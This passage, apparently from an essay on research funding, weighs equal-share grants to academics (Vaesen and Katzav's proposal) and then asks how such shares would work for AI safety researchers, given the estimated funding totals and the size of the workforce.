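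The American figure is probably too high. It assumes that universities pay faculty salaries, but the professors in Myers and Tham's survey drew about $25,000 a year in salary from grants, which would use up about a fifth of the share over five years. It also leaves out the overhead that universities charge on grants.

Another objection, reported in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, is that near-equal funding would discourage the best researchers, since some produce far more than others. Governments would also have less say over which problems scientists study. Vaesen and Katzav reply that less control could increase the variety of research, and that competition drives talented people out too. They also suggest a compromise in which 60% of academics, chosen mainly by their records, get a share. In the United States, each would have about $1 million over five years.

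Equal shares also leave no money to follow up good results. If the funder in the first example gave all 100 projects $100,000, it would reach all ten of the very good ones but could not expand any of them. Equal shares would be the better choice if $100,000 were enough to finish most of the work.

In AI safety, the hardest question would be who qualifies. Vaesen and Katzav could count university posts, but many safety researchers do not hold one. The funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or roughly $1.7 million for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate of the 2025 workforce. Shares that large would attract many more claimants. If there were 20,000, each would get about $93,000, and funders would have to decide which of them actually worked on AI safety.
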